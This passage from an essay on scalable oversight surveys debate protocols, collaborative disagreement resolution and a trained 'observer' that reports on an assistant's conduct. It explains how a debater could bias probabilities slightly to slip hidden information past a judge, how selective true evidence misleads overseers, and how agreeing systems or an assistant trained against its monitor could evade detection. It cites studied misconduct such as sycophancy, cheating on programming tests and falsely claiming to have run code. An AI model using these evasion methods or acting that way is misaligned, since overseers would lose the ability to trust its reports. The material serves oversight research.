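The opponent also has to be able to find the flaw and want to expose it. If both systems come from the same training and prefer the same outcome, a debate may give the judge two reports with the same bias. The judge has to recognise the better argument on the disputed point. Suppose she sides with the truth with probability j, whether the work is sound or flawed. In the deploy-or-hold example, she earns an average of 1.8j − 1.2 per job by following the debate, so j has to be at least 2/3 for her to break even. If she thinks j is 0.8 but it is really 0.6, she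 expects to gain 0.24 per job but loses 0.12 on average.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that weak judges cannot reliably settle difficult disputes. In their model, a judge with no ability picks between the two sides at random. They propose letting the two systems look for the point where they disagree and revise their answers, so that the judge often only has to confirm an agreed answer. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with this method and 49.2 per cent with debate.

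This gain comes from relying more on the reporters. If both systems settle on the same wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge will almost always accept it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the systems follow instructions and reason reliably, and think both methods are similarly vulnerable to dishonest models. An overseer who wrongly believes her systems are honest would lose one of the few benefits of debate here, a second system with a reason to object.

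A formal version of debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2024, requires much less work from the judge. One system claims that a long computation, whose steps may include human judgments, would probably end in "yes". It states a probability for the outcome of each step, and the two systems jointly generate the random number that decides the outcome, so neither controls it. The other system can object at any step. The judge then samples only that step repeatedly and rules on whether the stated probability was accurate enough. If nobody objects, the last outcome is the verdict.

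The judge therefore checks at most one step, however long the computation is. But with the protocol's constants, that check takes about 20 million samples, even for the least error-sensitive computations the theorem covers. The protocol also relies on the second system to object to false steps. If that system misses one or lets it pass, the judge accepts the first system's claim without checking it.

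### What a correct verdict leaves open

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence what the judge believes about other things. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is, while choosing evidence that suggests neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge would reach the right verdict, but might also come to believe in a cause that nobody had argued about or checked.

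In the formal debate protocol, suppose a hidden fact has two possible values. The debater adds a small amount Δ to every probability it states if the fact has one value, and subtracts Δ if it has the other. When Δ is small enough, an honest opponent almost never has grounds to object, and the debater's chance of winning barely changes. But over many steps, the judge's view of the debate carries more and more information about the fact. This information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until it approaches complete information about the fact.

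The protocol's constants keep these shifts tiny. The proof covers a Δ below 1/2,400, so a clear signal would take roughly a million steps. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary debates in words, which have no such limit on how a debater selects and arranges true statements. The problem is probably larger there.

Holland and colleagues' theorem also measures how much information passes to the judge, not whether she ends up with false beliefs. By Blackwell's argument, the extra information could not hurt her on average if she understood how the debater chose its statements. The harm comes when she is wrong about how it chose them.

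In an example adapted from their appendix, an agent has to find one flaw in a code base with two modules, A and B. One module has three times as many flaws as the other, and the overseer thinks each is equally likely to be the worse one. If the agent picks at random among all the flaws, a flaw in B should raise her belief that B is worse to 0.75. If it only looks in B, it will find a flaw there whichever module is worse, and her belief should stay at 0.5. The flaw is real either way, so any check of it will pass. Suppose that rewriting B gains 1 if B is the worse module and loses 2 if it isn't. An overseer who assumes a random search will rewrite B, and if the agent only looked there, she loses 0.5 on average.

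As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent object when the stated probabilities lean in one direction over a run of recent steps. With W steps in the run, the judge can detect shifts about √W times smaller than before. A debater who shifts its reports by more than the detectable amount wins at most one time in 150, while one who doesn't shift them still wins at least three times in five when its claim is true. The test requires more work from the judge and catches only a persistent lean. A judge who treats a passed test as proof that the debate carried no other message would again have the wrong model.

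### Observers trained to report on the model

Overseers can also get a second account of what the AI system did from a source with different incentives. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an *observer*, a separate role added to the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer answers questions about the assistant, the role that talks to users. These questions and answers stay out of the assistant's context, and the observer's training rewards accuracy rather than pleasing anyone.

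The training uses questions whose answers the researchers can check. In some, the observer sees a user's prompt and predicts what the assistant will do, and the researchers check the prediction by sampling the assistant's answers. In others, the researchers give the assistant a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer has to infer it from the reply. The training also keeps the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

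The researchers tested the observer on five kinds of misconduct that it had not trained on, including changing an ethical judgment to agree with the user, cheating on programming tests and claiming to have run code that never ran. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

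| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training, applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant on general examples of honesty | 0.864 |
| A larger model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| A decoder reading the model's internal activations | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |
| Other models given the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row suggests that the observer benefits from sharing the assistant's weights, not only from its training data. Reasoning before answering didn't help. With reasoning, the observer scored 0.823, about the same as a larger model that read the transcript and reasoned in the same way.

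An overseer needs to know the catch rate, which AUROC alone doesn't determine. If the suspicion scores of honest and dishonest reports followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.907 would let her stop 75 per cent of the false "sound" reports while wrongly stopping 12 per cent of the true ones. In the deploy-or-hold example, she would then earn 0.23 per job even if the reporter knew which jobs were flawed and labelled everything "sound". If the catch rate were only 25 per cent, she would lose 0.37 per job.

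The definition of a lie also limits what an overseer can conclude. In one of the tests, the researchers asked the model a science question 15 times in neutral wording and took its usual answer as its belief. They then added a sentence about a harmful purpose and counted a changed answer as a lie. This definition is sensible for a test, but it would class a model as truthful if it gave the same false answer in every setting. Even a perfect lie detector would miss a system that sincerely reports flawed work as sound.

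The observer is also a reporter, so the overseer needs a model of it too. Its training rewards answers that match checks on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues proved that such rewards cannot guarantee honesty, even if every check is correct. They also apply their result to systems that are not agents, so it bears on an observer that only answers questions. The observer's accuracy on checkable questions doesn't show what it would report about matters nobody can check.

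The observer is also not independent of the assistant. After the observer was trained, simply asking the assistant worked much better, with AUROC rising from 0.776 to 0.892. This side effect was welcome, but it shows that training one role changes the other, so a fault in the assistant could also spread to the observer. If both tend to fail on the same jobs, an overseer who treats their reports as independent evidence will be too confident when they agree.

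The evidence so far comes from one model. It includes no tests on systems deliberately trained to pursue hidden goals, and the test for cheating on programming tasks had only 40 cases. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because this could teach the assistant to evade the observer. A catch rate measured before that training would then be too high.
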